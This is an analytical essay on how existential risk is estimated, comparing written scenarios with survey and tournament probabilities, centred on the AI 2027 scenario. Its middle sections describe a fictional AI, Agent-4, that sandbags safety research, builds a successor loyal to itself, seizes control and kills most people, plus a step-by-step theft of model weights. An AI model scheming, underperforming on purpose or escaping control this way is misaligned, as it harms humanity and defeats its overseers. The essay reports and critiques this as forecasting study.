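# Scenarios and probabilities in estimating existential risk

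## What is being estimated, and two ways to estimate it

An existential catastrophe is an event that kills every human being, or leaves people alive but permanently and drastically reduces what humanity could become. The definition goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, which applies it to all intelligent life that began on Earth. An existential risk is the chance of such a catastrophe within a stated period. Possible causes include nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts and artificial intelligence (AI) that people can no longer control. None of them has caused an existential catastrophe so far, so anyone estimating the chance of one has no past cases to count.

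People estimate existential risk in two broad ways. Some write scenarios, each describing a particular chain of events that ends in a stated outcome, such as a laboratory leak followed by a failed quarantine and a pandemic that no vaccine stops. Others estimate an aggregate probability, which is the chance of the outcome by any route within the period. They may ask experts or forecasters for that figure directly, or they may work from a proxy, which is something measurable that stands in for a probability nobody can observe, such as a count of near misses. The two approaches can lead to different conclusions. For example, a person may find every story about an AI catastrophe far-fetched and then read a survey of specialists whose average estimate is well above zero.

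*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) uses "probability" for a degree of belief and "frequency" for the results of repeated trials. In these terms, the probability of an event that can happen only once is a degree of belief. Kaplan and Garrick calibrate degrees of belief against frequencies with a lottery basket of a thousand numbered coupons: giving an event a probability of 0.632 means being as confident of it as of drawing, blindfolded, a coupon numbered 632 or less. The probability depends on what the person knows. In their example, a man in Los Angeles would have called it perfectly safe to reach into his mailbox, because he did not know that someone had put a rattlesnake there. Lack of knowledge can also raise the estimate, as in Bostrom's example. Before the first atomic test, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists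 now know it could not have, but Bostrom counts it as a real existential risk at the time because nobody could then rule it out.

### The outcome and the period

The second half of Bostrom's definition covers a world tyranny that never ends and a superintelligent machine that takes over and pursues badly chosen goals, whether or not anyone dies. A forecaster can therefore consistently give 2% to human extinction through AI and 5% to a permanent loss of human control over it. If a critic replies that the chance of "AI catastrophe" is 1%, it is unclear which of the two figures he disputes.

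Researchers use the term "existential risk" loosely enough to cause confusion. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, treats existential risk and extinction risk as interchangeable for its purposes. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, collected 67 published claims about the likelihood of 13 kinds of hazard. They found that some claims concerned extinction, others the collapse of civilisation or a lesser global disaster, and others no particular severity. Baum (2020), in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, replied that an estimate has to account for severity because the probability depends on it. Estimates can also be vague about the cause. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe from "unaligned artificial intelligence" at about 1 in 10 over the next hundred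 years, and *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* objects that he never states precisely which failures of AI that phrase covers.

Engineers often include the time period in the definition of risk. In *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, Paté-Cornell (2025) defines risk, in one sense, as the probability that a system fails "in a given time frame". If a danger has the same probability p every year, the chance that it occurs at least once in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A risk of 0.1% a year is about 9.5% over a century, so two people who agree about the danger can quote figures almost a hundredfold apart if one gives the annual risk and the other gives the risk over a century.

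Published estimates are easy to compare wrongly because they cover different periods, and some specify no period at all. Beard and colleagues cite two results from the "doomsday argument", a method of estimating how long humanity is likely to last from the place of present-day people in the whole of human history. One version gives a chance of less than 2.5% that humanity fails to last another 5,100 years. Another gives 20% for the next century alone. A steady risk that reaches 2.5% in 5,100 years is only about 0.05% a century, so the second estimate is about 400 times the first, rather than the eight times suggested by the raw percentages. Bostrom puts the chance of existential disaster at 25% or more but doesn't specify a period. A 25% chance would mean a risk of roughly 0.3% a year if spread over a century, and 0.03% a year if spread over a thousand years.

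These conversions assume a constant risk, which is unrealistic for a technology that changes from year to year. They also leave out how people will respond to the danger. Beard and colleagues generally read the estimates in their survey as "business as usual" figures, which assume that people will keep reducing the risk about as much as they did when the estimator wrote.

### Why past frequencies do not settle the matter

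Insurers price car insurance by counting past accidents. The count for existential catastrophes is zero, which can be weak evidence of safety. Beard and colleagues imagine asteroids of a certain size that hit the Earth with a probability of 0.004 a year. A century of records would have about a 67% chance of containing no impact, so a lack of recorded impacts would not prove that the Earth was safe.

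Humanity has survived volcanoes and asteroids for hundreds of thousands of years, which is a reason to think that the annual risk of extinction from natural hazards is low. The record for nuclear weapons is too short to rule out even a 0.1% annual chance of existential catastrophe. If they had carried that risk since 1945, humanity would still have had a better than 90% chance of avoiding such a catastrophe until now. There is hardly any record for machines more capable than people.

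A further difficulty is that if extinction had happened, nobody would be here to count it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that observed frequencies therefore systematically understate catastrophes that leave no observers. Even if life on most Earth-like planets dies out early, any observers will be on a planet where life survived, and its record will show only survival. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts that nobody could find such a catastrophe in the record but denies that this biases the estimate. Thomas argues that what people ought to believe depends on the evidence they have, and that it does not matter in itself that they could hardly have had different evidence.

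If Thomas is right, the long human past is ordinary evidence against a high rate of natural extinction. The dispute matters less for recent technologies, because their record is too short to be reassuring on either view. The argument also doesn't apply to existential catastrophes that leave survivors to record them, such as a permanent tyranny.

### Where the two methods come from

Herman Kahn and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, began using scenarios in the 1950s to show the US Air Force how different sequences of events could lead to nuclear war with the Soviet Union. In *The Use of Scenarios*, Kahn (1967) describes a scenario as "a hypothetical sequence of events that could lead plausibly to the situation envisaged", and insists that it is not a tool for prediction. Millett (2009) recounts in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* that Kahn therefore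 attached no probabilities to scenarios, and neither did the planners at the oil company Shell who made the method famous in the 1970s. One of their reasons was that a team could usually agree on which scenarios were plausible but hardly ever on how probable they were. Millett, who worked on more than a hundred scenario projects, thinks probabilities are often worth including, because without them teams and executives gravitate to whichever story they find most interesting.

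Engineers, meanwhile, were estimating the probabilities of chains of events. According to BINUS University's *History of Risk Assessment* (2020), Bell Telephone Laboratories introduced the fault tree in 1962, in a study of the Minuteman missile's launch controls. A fault tree is a diagram that traces a failure back to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology applied the technique to nuclear power. He planned to add up the probabilities of innumerable chains of component failures to get one overall accident risk, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The resulting Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated the probability of a reactor core meltdown, which had never happened before, according to *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), by the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory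 Commission. Outside reviewers praised the study's method but called some of its calculations "indefensible". Bostrom's 2002 paper applied both scenarios and probabilities to existential risk. Its "direct" method lists the ways in which things could go wrong, gives each a probability and subtracts the sum from one to get the chance of success. Its "indirect" method reasons from general facts instead, such as the absence of any sign of extraterrestrial civilisations.

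By 2013 many estimates had been published, but Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel argued that none rested on a rigorous method. They compared seven methods on criteria such as effort required, transparency, credibility with policymakers and accuracy in other fields. The simplest was to ask a person for an overall judgement after some reflection. Another was to divide the risk into mutually exclusive threats and judge each one. A third was to record how far each piece of evidence supports survival and how far it supports extinction, without requiring the two to add up to 100%. In an example from Beard and colleagues, human adaptability might lend 30% to survival over the next thousand years and 10% to extinction, leaving 60% committed to neither. Tonn and Stiefel also considered Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked events with a conditional probability at each link, and two kinds of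 computer-aided modelling.

Their remaining candidate method combines the two traditions. The assessor imagines one way humanity could die out and asks how typical it is, both of all possible futures and of those that end in extinction. The assessor repeats this until the scenarios cover most of the ways that come to mind, and only then estimates what share of all futures ends in extinction, using the scenarios as anchors.

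Tonn and Stiefel recommended combining methods, with a panel of experts seeing the results of all of them before giving a final judgement. Beard and colleagues object that this would merge quite different perspectives and introduce new bias. The objection is fair, because a panel that has already seen the other figures can't serve as an independent check on them. But keeping the methods apart doesn't show whether a list of scenarios and an aggregate estimate disagree, or what to do if they do. Two rules of probability are enough to answer both questions.

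### Two rules

The first rule is that a chain of events is never more probable than any of its links. For two events,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A),

and since the last factor cannot exceed 1, the product cannot exceed P(A). By the same reasoning it cannot exceed P(B). Longer chains go the same way. Four steps, each with an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, give 41%, and a fifth such step brings the total down to 33%. Added detail can therefore lower the probability of a story or leave it unchanged, never raise it, although people asked to judge such stories often answer as if it could. It does not follow that an outcome is improbable because each detailed story about it is. Any one full account of how a particular person will die is very unlikely to come true, and the person will certainly die.

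The second rule connects the stories to the total. Kaplan and Garrick point out that the entries on an engineer's list are really categories: "pipe break" stands for breaks of many kinds and sizes. Routes to an existential catastrophe are categories in the same way. If no catastrophe falls under two of them, then

aggregate probability = P(route 1) + P(route 2) + … + P(route n) + unlisted risk.

A nuclear war that breaks out during a pandemic might count as both a nuclear risk and a pandemic risk. Adding the two risks would then count it twice, so the analyst must either subtract the overlap or decide in advance where such cases belong. The unlisted risk is the part of the total that comes from scenarios nobody has written down. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study had said they were worried about the accidents its makers had not thought of, and Kaplan and Garrick responded by adding a category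 called "other" to the list. Bostrom's lists include an entry for "something unforeseen". Estimating the probability of such an entry is a separate, hard problem.

Suppose an analyst names three separate routes to existential catastrophe this century and gives them probabilities of 2%, 1% and 0.5%, for a total of 3.5%. She also estimates the aggregate risk by some other means, perhaps a survey, and gets 6%. If all four figures are right, the routes she didn't list account for the remaining 2.5%, more than any route she named.

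But she got the 2.5% by subtraction, so any error in the numbers she used carries over into it. She may have set the listed routes too low. The people in the survey may have guessed too high. Or they may have been asked about any existential catastrophe while she was thinking only of extinction, in which case part of the gap comes from the difference between the questions. If the true aggregate could lie anywhere between 4% and 8%, the remainder runs from 0.5% to 4.5%, even if her figures for the listed routes are exact. Her figures would be clearly mistaken only if the aggregate were smaller than the sum of the listed routes, as it would be at 3%. The remainder would then be negative, which a probability can't be, so at least one of her figures would have to change.

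### Possible, likely, and likely by this route

People often confuse three claims about existential risk: that a catastrophe is possible, that it is likely, and that a given route is the likely one. The analyst in the example thinks a catastrophe is possible. She puts its probability at 6%, so she does not think it likely in the everyday sense, though she may well think it likely enough to act on. Her leading route, at 2%, makes up a third of the total. If an opponent showed that this route was impossible, her estimate would fall to 4%, other things equal, and some danger would remain.

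Bostrom's 2002 paper makes all three kinds of claim. It lists disasters from particle-physics experiments as possible, even though they seem impossible under the best current theories. It puts the overall chance of existential disaster at 25% or more. It also tentatively ranks the routes to sudden extinction, with the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and nuclear war second. A reader could accept either the ranking or the 25% estimate and reject the other.

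Beard and colleagues describe a case that shows the difference between the first two claims. The researcher David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease how probable it was that a natural disease would kill a billion people. They tended to reject the question, disputing that this could ever happen. Manheim pressed them for a fundamental reason why it was impossible, and had them work out what properties the disease would need. The group then gave usable answers that agreed reasonably well. One specialist still held that it was impossible, now arguing that public health services would always respond well enough to stop it. Imagining the disease had answered most of the objections that it was impossible, but the specialists still had to use their own judgement to estimate how probable it was.

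## What a written scenario can show

David Manheim's disease specialists gave usable probabilities only after they had worked out what properties the disease would need. People who write full scenarios take that exercise much further. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a story in which AI takes control of the world, with dates, spending figures and imaginary companies. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher who founded the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group.

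In the story, an American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own AI research. China steals a copy of OpenBrain's best model early in 2027, which brings the two countries within months of each other in AI development. By September OpenBrain has a system called Agent-4 that does AI research better than any person. Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from the ones OpenBrain tried to train into it. Warning signs appear, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on, and Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's interests. The AIs spend two years building robots and factories, then kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain switches to a safer design just in time, and a small group of people controls the AIs.

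The authors wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, asking "what would happen next" until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. According to the website edition, they also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Some of their numerical forecasts shaped the story more than others. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, said in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the forecast of computing power came early and went straight into the story. The forecast of when AI would automate coding came late, and moving the plot to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting. That forecast mainly explained the authors' reasoning, so an error in it would damage the dates more than the plot.

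### Steps, requirements and weak points

Writing out each step of a scenario tests whether the mechanism is coherent, because the writer has to find someone with the means and motive to cause each event. An appendix to *AI 2027* does this for China's theft of an AI model. The thieves need an employee's administrator access to copy the model, a file of about 2.5 terabytes. They copy it in 25 pieces from separate servers, slowly enough to avoid a conspicuous jump in traffic. With this much detail, a reader who doubts the theft can dispute specific claims, and a security team can see what to fix, such as how much data one administrator can send out unnoticed.

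A scenario can also show that a disputed assumption is unnecessary. In *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on AI risk, Nintil observes that stories of AI takeover usually rely on advanced nanotechnology, on AI that rapidly redesigns itself to be more intelligent, or on superhuman persuasion. Nintil rules out all of these, leaves the AI with speed, perfect memory and superior planning, and still finds stories in which it is dangerous. Doubts about nanomachines are therefore not enough to dismiss the risk. But Nintil also assumes that the AI has an explicitly harmful goal and that safety research has failed, so the stories bear on whether such an AI could win a conflict with humanity and leave open whether anyone will build one.

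A branch in a scenario shows where someone could intervene. Lifland told AXRP that the authors wrote two endings partly to show which decisions separate success from failure. They also tried to write a good ending that would still work if making AI safe took much longer than two or three months, but failed because they could not make the necessary politics seem realistic. Their failure is evidence about what a few well-informed people could imagine in 2025, and they learned from it which part of the problem they had no answer to.

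Because the events come in order, a scenario also suggests what observers might see early. In the story, Agent-3, an older AI in charge of evaluating Agent-4, runs a test that a real company could also run. It finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their performance on some safety research, as if they had been using part of their ability to do the work badly.

Scenarios also help people find out where they disagree. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked Lifland about an argument from an earlier guest, Guive Assadi. Assadi argued that if many AIs with different aims share the world, each will expect better AIs to replace it one day, and so has a reason to uphold property rights that protect the obsolete, including humans. Lifland answered that intelligence has limits, so the AIs would not always have better successors to fear. Filan replied that reaching those limits might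 take a long time. Within minutes, they had moved from whether AIs would dispossess humanity to the narrower question of how long AIs will keep improving.

### The arithmetic of detail

A written scenario doesn't show how likely its outcome is. The two endings of *AI 2027* start from roughly the same premises, and a reader can follow either without finding a contradiction. The authors' view that the race ending is more likely comes from their beliefs about governments, companies and AI training, which they could hold without having written either ending.

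A detailed scenario is unlikely to come true exactly as written. If it contains ten details, each 90% likely given the ones before, the chance that all ten come true is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. For twenty details at 80% each, the chance is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. *AI 2027* has far more than twenty details, and its authors thought some of them unlikely. Lifland recalled giving the particular goals that the AIs acquire a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. Adding one detail at 15% to the ten at 90% lowers the chance from 35% to about 5%.

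A critic might conclude that the catastrophe is improbable too. That would follow only if the catastrophe needed every detail. Suppose that of twenty details at 80%, the outcome depends on just three: AI surpasses people at research, it acquires goals of its own, and nobody stops it in time. The other seventeen settle matters such as the month, the company and the weapon. Then

P(the three steps) = 0.8³ ≈ 51%

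P(the exact story) = 0.8³ × 0.8¹⁷ ≈ 1%.

The 80% figures are made up, but they show that an outcome can be more likely than not even if a story about how it happens has only a 1% chance of coming true. The critic can lower the 51% only by arguing against one of the three steps, not by doubting the month or the weapon.

Writers who try to be careful by always choosing the most likely next event can end up with too few drastic events. Lifland gives the example of a drastic event with a 3% chance of happening in any given month. Since it probably won't happen in any one month, the writer describes two years without it. Yet the chance of at least one such event in 24 months is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably contains too few surprises for this reason, though each added surprise would have given critics something else to call far-fetched.

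### When one story can stand for many

Defenders of a scenario often reply that it is only representative of a larger class. That reply needs a definite meaning. Let C be the class of futures that share the story's essential steps. Then

P(outcome) ≥ P(C) × P(outcome, given C).

A story can be evidence about the last factor if changing its other details would not change the ending. How the writer chose those details also matters. If the writer picked them because they lead to disaster, the story shows only that some members of the class end that way. The story is little help in estimating P(C), which requires trends, surveys or other evidence.

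The biological weapon in *AI 2027* passes this test, at least in the authors' view. Lifland thinks that once everyone defers to misaligned AIs that run everything, the result doesn't depend on which weapon they use. The authors are less sure that the AIs would kill everyone. Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI would do so below 50%, and many of the other authors were close to 50% when they wrote the story, since sparing people would require little of the AIs. A permanent loss of human control is an existential catastrophe whether or not people survive, so the race ending could be typical of existential catastrophes from AI and still be a poor guide to the risk of extinction.

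The Chinese theft is harder to replace, because OpenBrain's leaders hesitate to pause Agent-4 when China is only two months behind, and without that pressure they might decide differently. But AI Futures Project had imagined OpenBrain's competitors 3 to 9 months behind it, and its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the real lead among top American companies at 0 to 2 months. Domestic competition could therefore create the pressure that the theft creates in the story, if American companies and officials would respond to domestic rivals as they do to China in the story.

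AI 2027's authors say they wrote its race ending without aiming for any particular outcome, then wrote the slowdown ending because they wanted a more hopeful one. The race ending is therefore more likely to be typical of what they expected, while the slowdown ending mainly shows that they could imagine success.

### What the authors and their critics dispute

The title *AI 2027* led many readers to think that the authors were confident about 2027. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists newspapers that made this mistake. The authors had called 2027 the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning here AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work. Kokotajlo's median, the date by which he thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving, was 2028, and Lifland's was 2031.

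A forecast's most likely year can be earlier than its median when it has a long tail of late dates. Someone might give 20% to 2027, 15% each to 2028 and 2029, and spread the remaining 50% over the following decades. The most likely year is then 2027, while the median is the end of 2029. One author, commenting on *My AI predictions for 2027*, placed the scenario at roughly the 80th percentile for aggressiveness, meaning about an 80% chance that progress would be slower.

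By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved later, to the end of 2030. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then reported a shift to earlier dates, with Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers, moving from late 2029 to mid-2028. The plot of *AI 2027* stayed the same through all these revisions, because the new evidence was about the pace of progress.

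The most detailed criticism concerns the model behind the dates and comes from titotal (2025), a pseudonymous computational physicist, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. The model extrapolated the length of coding task that AI can complete, and it gave considerable weight to a superexponential curve, on which each doubling takes less time than the last. If each doubling takes a tenth less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into ten times the time taken by the first, so the curve reaches infinity on a definite date. titotal found the arguments for this shape conceptually flawed and objected above all to people basing life decisions on such a model.

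The authors conceded that a graph they had shared on social media did not show a typical run of the model, and they dropped one of their arguments for the superexponential curve. Lifland told AXRP that he accepted some of the technical objections but almost none of those about the exercise's value. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response to titotal, praises the critique. Its author had already set the chance of superexponential growth to about zero when trying out the code. Another reader asked which less shoddy model to use for planning instead.

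titotal has the better of the argument about the original dates, since the authors revised their model in response. The criticism matters less for the plot, because Agent-4 could acquire the wrong goals in 2035 as easily as in 2027. It matters a great deal to anyone who read the story as a reason to act within two years.

### How the predictions stood in 2026

*AI 2027* contains dated predictions, so its authors could grade them. They write a detailed trajectory, wait, and check whether events are roughly following it. If so, they estimate how fast events are moving compared with the scenario and adjust their expectations.

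In February 2026 they found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They averaged by category so that computing power, which accounted for seven of the 15 predictions and was mostly on schedule, would not dominate. A simple mean of all 15 gives 75%. In the latest grading, from August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead put the pace at roughly 70–90% (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). They had removed some older predictions by then, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so part of the improvement may come from that change.

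People outside the project have also compared the scenario with events. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) ranks it among the most accurate forecasts of recent AI progress. His ranking is only partly independent because he takes the 70–90% figure from the scenario's authors, but he adds a comparison of revenues. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) finds the technical forecasts roughly on track and the forecast about Chinese politics wrong.

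| Prediction in *AI 2027* | What happened | Source of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, by mid-2025 | Best score 74.5% | AI Futures Project |
| Leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI worth $500 billion as of October 2025 | AI Futures Project |
| Leading company's annualised revenue at $18 billion by late 2025 | OpenAI at about $20 billion | AI Futures Project |
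| Largest AI company's annualised revenue at $38 billion in September 2026 | Anthropic at about $65 billion | Todd |
| Chinese models about six months behind in mid-2026 | About four months behind on one index, which may understate the gap | *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* |
| Leading company secure against top criminal hackers and insiders by mid-2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI probably short of that standard | *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* |
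| China starts to merge its AI projects in mid-2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still competing in December | Nardo |

The authors' largest error concerned public attention to AI, which had not risen in the survey they chose to measure it. They suspect the survey was a poor measure.

Nardo sees the same pattern in *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Kokotajlo wrote alone in 2021. It correctly described chatbots that write notes to themselves as they reason, and training runs costing more than $100 million. It also predicted a surge of AI propaganda, which turned out smaller than Kokotajlo had feared, and an internet split into separate ideological networks, which did not happen. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, calls the 2021 scenario "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the four years that followed in *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten.

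The record is good evidence that these authors can extrapolate technical trends, but much weaker evidence about the catastrophe. The predictions graded so far cover 2025 and 2026, and the authors warned from the start that their uncertainty grows substantially after that. They thought the next stage could plausibly go up to five times slower or faster than in the story. Which of the two endings occurs depends on a committee's vote and on relations between the United States and China, and the authors' forecasts have been least accurate on politics. A correct forecast of revenue also doesn't make it more likely that an AI will acquire the goals of Agent-4.

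### Why there are few such stories

*AI 2027* is unusual. Dakara and Pfau keep an index of such narratives, *AI Risk Concrete Stories*, on the forum LessWrong, and one version listed only 44 posts. Some of those are not stories. One is a news report about a British prime minister's plans for a meeting with Joe Biden.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who has written some concrete accounts himself, once offered several guesses about why there are so few. The first was that "Anything concrete is almost certainly wrong", so writers retreat to vaguer stories that are more likely to be true. He also guessed that any detailed story written in a reasonable time will contain mistakes obvious to a reader with the right background, who may use them against the author's whole view. The work is slow and hard, and it is unclear what anyone should do with the result. Finally, many of the people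 most interested in the subject expect AI to improve so suddenly that they see little to describe.

Nintil suspects that a further reason is what the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named Vingean uncertainty. A person can be confident that a much more capable agent will reach its goal without being able to predict how. For example, a spectator can expect the Go program AlphaGo to beat a strong player but be unable to guess its next move. If a superintelligent AI would always find a way to win, there seems little point in working out how it would do so.

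Nintil accepts the principle as a caution but rejects the conclusion. People know roughly what physics allows, and they can foresee that an AI in conflict with humanity would try to gather resources and protect itself, probably starting with hacking, bribery and impersonation. They could make those things harder without anticipating every plan. The AlphaGo comparison explains why nobody can describe the winning moves of a player already known to be stronger. But many sceptics doubt that AI would have such an advantage over humanity, and the comparison gives them no reason to think it would.

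One reason to write more scenarios is to persuade people. Nintil thinks outsiders dismiss the risk because the usual stories sound like science fiction, and that plainer ones would persuade them. But a story can persuade people without being probable, as later evidence on judgement will show.

The better argument for scenarios is that they expose gaps in plans. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which sets out the plan its authors consider the least bad. During its preparation, Lifland told AXRP that it would show the US government acting as the authors hoped. Many people have proposed treaties to slow AI down, but Lifland argued that writing a scenario forces people to decide what all the rules would be and what each country would try to do about them. It matters little for this purpose that the exact story will never happen. If a treaty fails in a story because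 nobody can check where the chips are, its drafters have found a problem that would arise in many other futures too.

*AI 2027* also encouraged critics to write rival scenarios and offered thousands of dollars in prizes, but the response disappointed Lifland. When only one scenario is prominent, readers have nothing to compare it with and may come to treat it as the only way things could go wrong.

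### Should scenarios carry probabilities?

In 2001, climate researchers argued publicly about whether scenarios should be given probabilities. The year before, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100, based on different assumptions about population, economic growth and technology, without assigning a probability to any of them. Its next assessment projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8 °C by the end of the century, largely because emissions differed between the scenarios and the climate's response was uncertain.

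In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001), the climatologist Stephen Schneider objected to experts presenting a range of scenarios without probabilities. Policymakers deciding how much to spend on prevention need to know how likely the top of the range is. If the experts don't tell them, Schneider argued, policymakers will assign their own probabilities, perhaps by treating every scenario as equally likely, even though they know less about the subject than the experts do.

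Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001). They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated measurement, and nobody can repeat the twenty-first century. Future emissions depend on what people choose to do. They feared that expert guesses would give a false impression of knowledge and lead people to dismiss real uncertainty.

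The first part of the reply is weak if a probability is a degree of belief, as Kaplan and Garrick hold. The point about choice is stronger, because a forecast of emissions may change the policies that determine emissions. One way round this is to state the policy and give a probability that applies only if governments follow it. The AI Futures Project adopted a version of this in August 2026, after realising that it had never made clear whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* specifies that the forecasts now assume progress as fast as is technically feasible.

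Granger Morgan and David Keith made a different criticism of scenarios without probabilities in *Improving the way we think about projecting future energy use and emissions of carbon dioxide* (2008). They argued that detailed storylines tend to narrow people's sense of what could happen, although scenario writers hope to widen it. The more detail a storyline contains, the more probable it seems to most people, and the harder they find it to imagine other routes to the same outcome. Users then become overconfident and underestimate the range of possible results. Morgan and Keith wanted analysts to start from a particular decision and estimate probabilities for the quantities that matter to it.

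In *Storylines* (2018), Theodore Shepherd and colleagues defended a method that assigns no probability. They define a storyline as a physically self-consistent course of past events or plausible future ones. For example, researchers take a storm that caused a flood and ask how much more rain the same weather pattern would bring in a warmer world. They can answer with some confidence, because air holds about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming. They know much less about whether warming will make that weather pattern more common.

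Researchers can use a storyline to study P(B, given A) without estimating P(A), where, in the rule for chains, A is the weather pattern and B is the flood. Shepherd and colleagues recommend this partly because people respond more readily to events than to probabilities, and partly because planners can start from a known weakness and work backwards to what would expose it. The method also lets researchers explore the limits of what is plausible without inventing a precise probability.

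This addresses Grübler and Nakicenovic's worry about false precision, but only part of Schneider's concern. A city can use a storyline to test whether its drains could handle a given storm. To decide whether larger drains are worth the money, it also needs some idea of how often such storms will occur.

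## Aggregate probabilities from surveys and forecasting tournaments

The most common way to get an aggregate probability of existential catastrophe is to ask people for their estimates. There are no records of such catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency, as a city can do for storms using decades of rainfall data. These estimates reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher resigning from the AI company Anthropic, accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

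Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon's concern and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) also reports two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gave about 50% without stating a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These three estimates can't be meaningfully averaged because they answer different questions. Surveys and forecasting tournaments ask many people the same question and then pool the answers.

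### From a question to a single figure

Small differences in the wording of a survey question can affect the answers. The largest series of surveys of AI researchers comes from AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2025) reports the 2023 round, which 2,778 researchers answered. Each respondent saw one of three versions of a question about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median was 5% for the version that asked how likely future AI advances were to cause this, 10% for one that asked about human inability to control AI causing it, and 5% for one that added a limit of 100 years.

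The median probability for loss of control was twice the median for AI advances in general, even though loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause the outcome and can't be more probable than all the ways together. Different people answered each version, and people like round numbers, so a modest difference in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. Wording had a much larger effect on when the same researchers expected advanced AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the median for "full automation of labor" differed by more than 69 years from the median for machines that can do most human jobs as well as a typical person.

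The choice of respondents matters at least as much. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people at an event on the subject at Harvard University. Before the event, their mean estimate was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the AI researchers who had answered nearly the same question. People who attend an event on AI risk are probably more worried than most. But other differences may also have contributed to the gap, since the organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question and offered ranges instead of a blank space, and AI had advanced for two years between the two surveys.

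Some organisers then let respondents discuss their answers. In a Delphi study, people anonymously give estimates and reasons over several rounds. They see what the others wrote and may revise their estimates. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous participant to sway the rest. Discussion can reveal that someone misread a question, but it also means the final answers are no longer independent of one another.

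Finally, the organisers pool the answers. Suppose five people put a risk at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 50%. The median, or middle answer, is 1%, and the mean is about 11%. If the most worried person moves from 50% to 90%, the mean rises to about 19% and the median stays at 1%. If the least worried person moves from 0.1% to one in a billion, neither the mean nor the median changes noticeably.

The mean is the right summary if each of the five people is equally likely to have the correct figure, because the overall probability is then the average of their answers. The median is less affected by one careless or exaggerated answer, but it would still be 1% if the two highest answers had both been 2%. Answers about existential risk are usually skewed like those in the example. The AI researchers' median was 5% and their mean 16.2%, so a journalist can make the risk sound about three times as high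 by quoting the mean instead of the median.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Forecasting tournaments normally reward people for accuracy once the outcome is known. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) point out that this works badly for existential risk, where feedback is slow and the stakes are extreme. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to improve forecasts, tried to address this problem in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022.

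About half of the tournament's 169 participants were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or other relevant subjects. The rest were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events in the near future. Rose Hadshar's summary of the results, written with FRI, lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts but counts answers from 88 superforecasters, so the first two numbers are probably the wrong way round.

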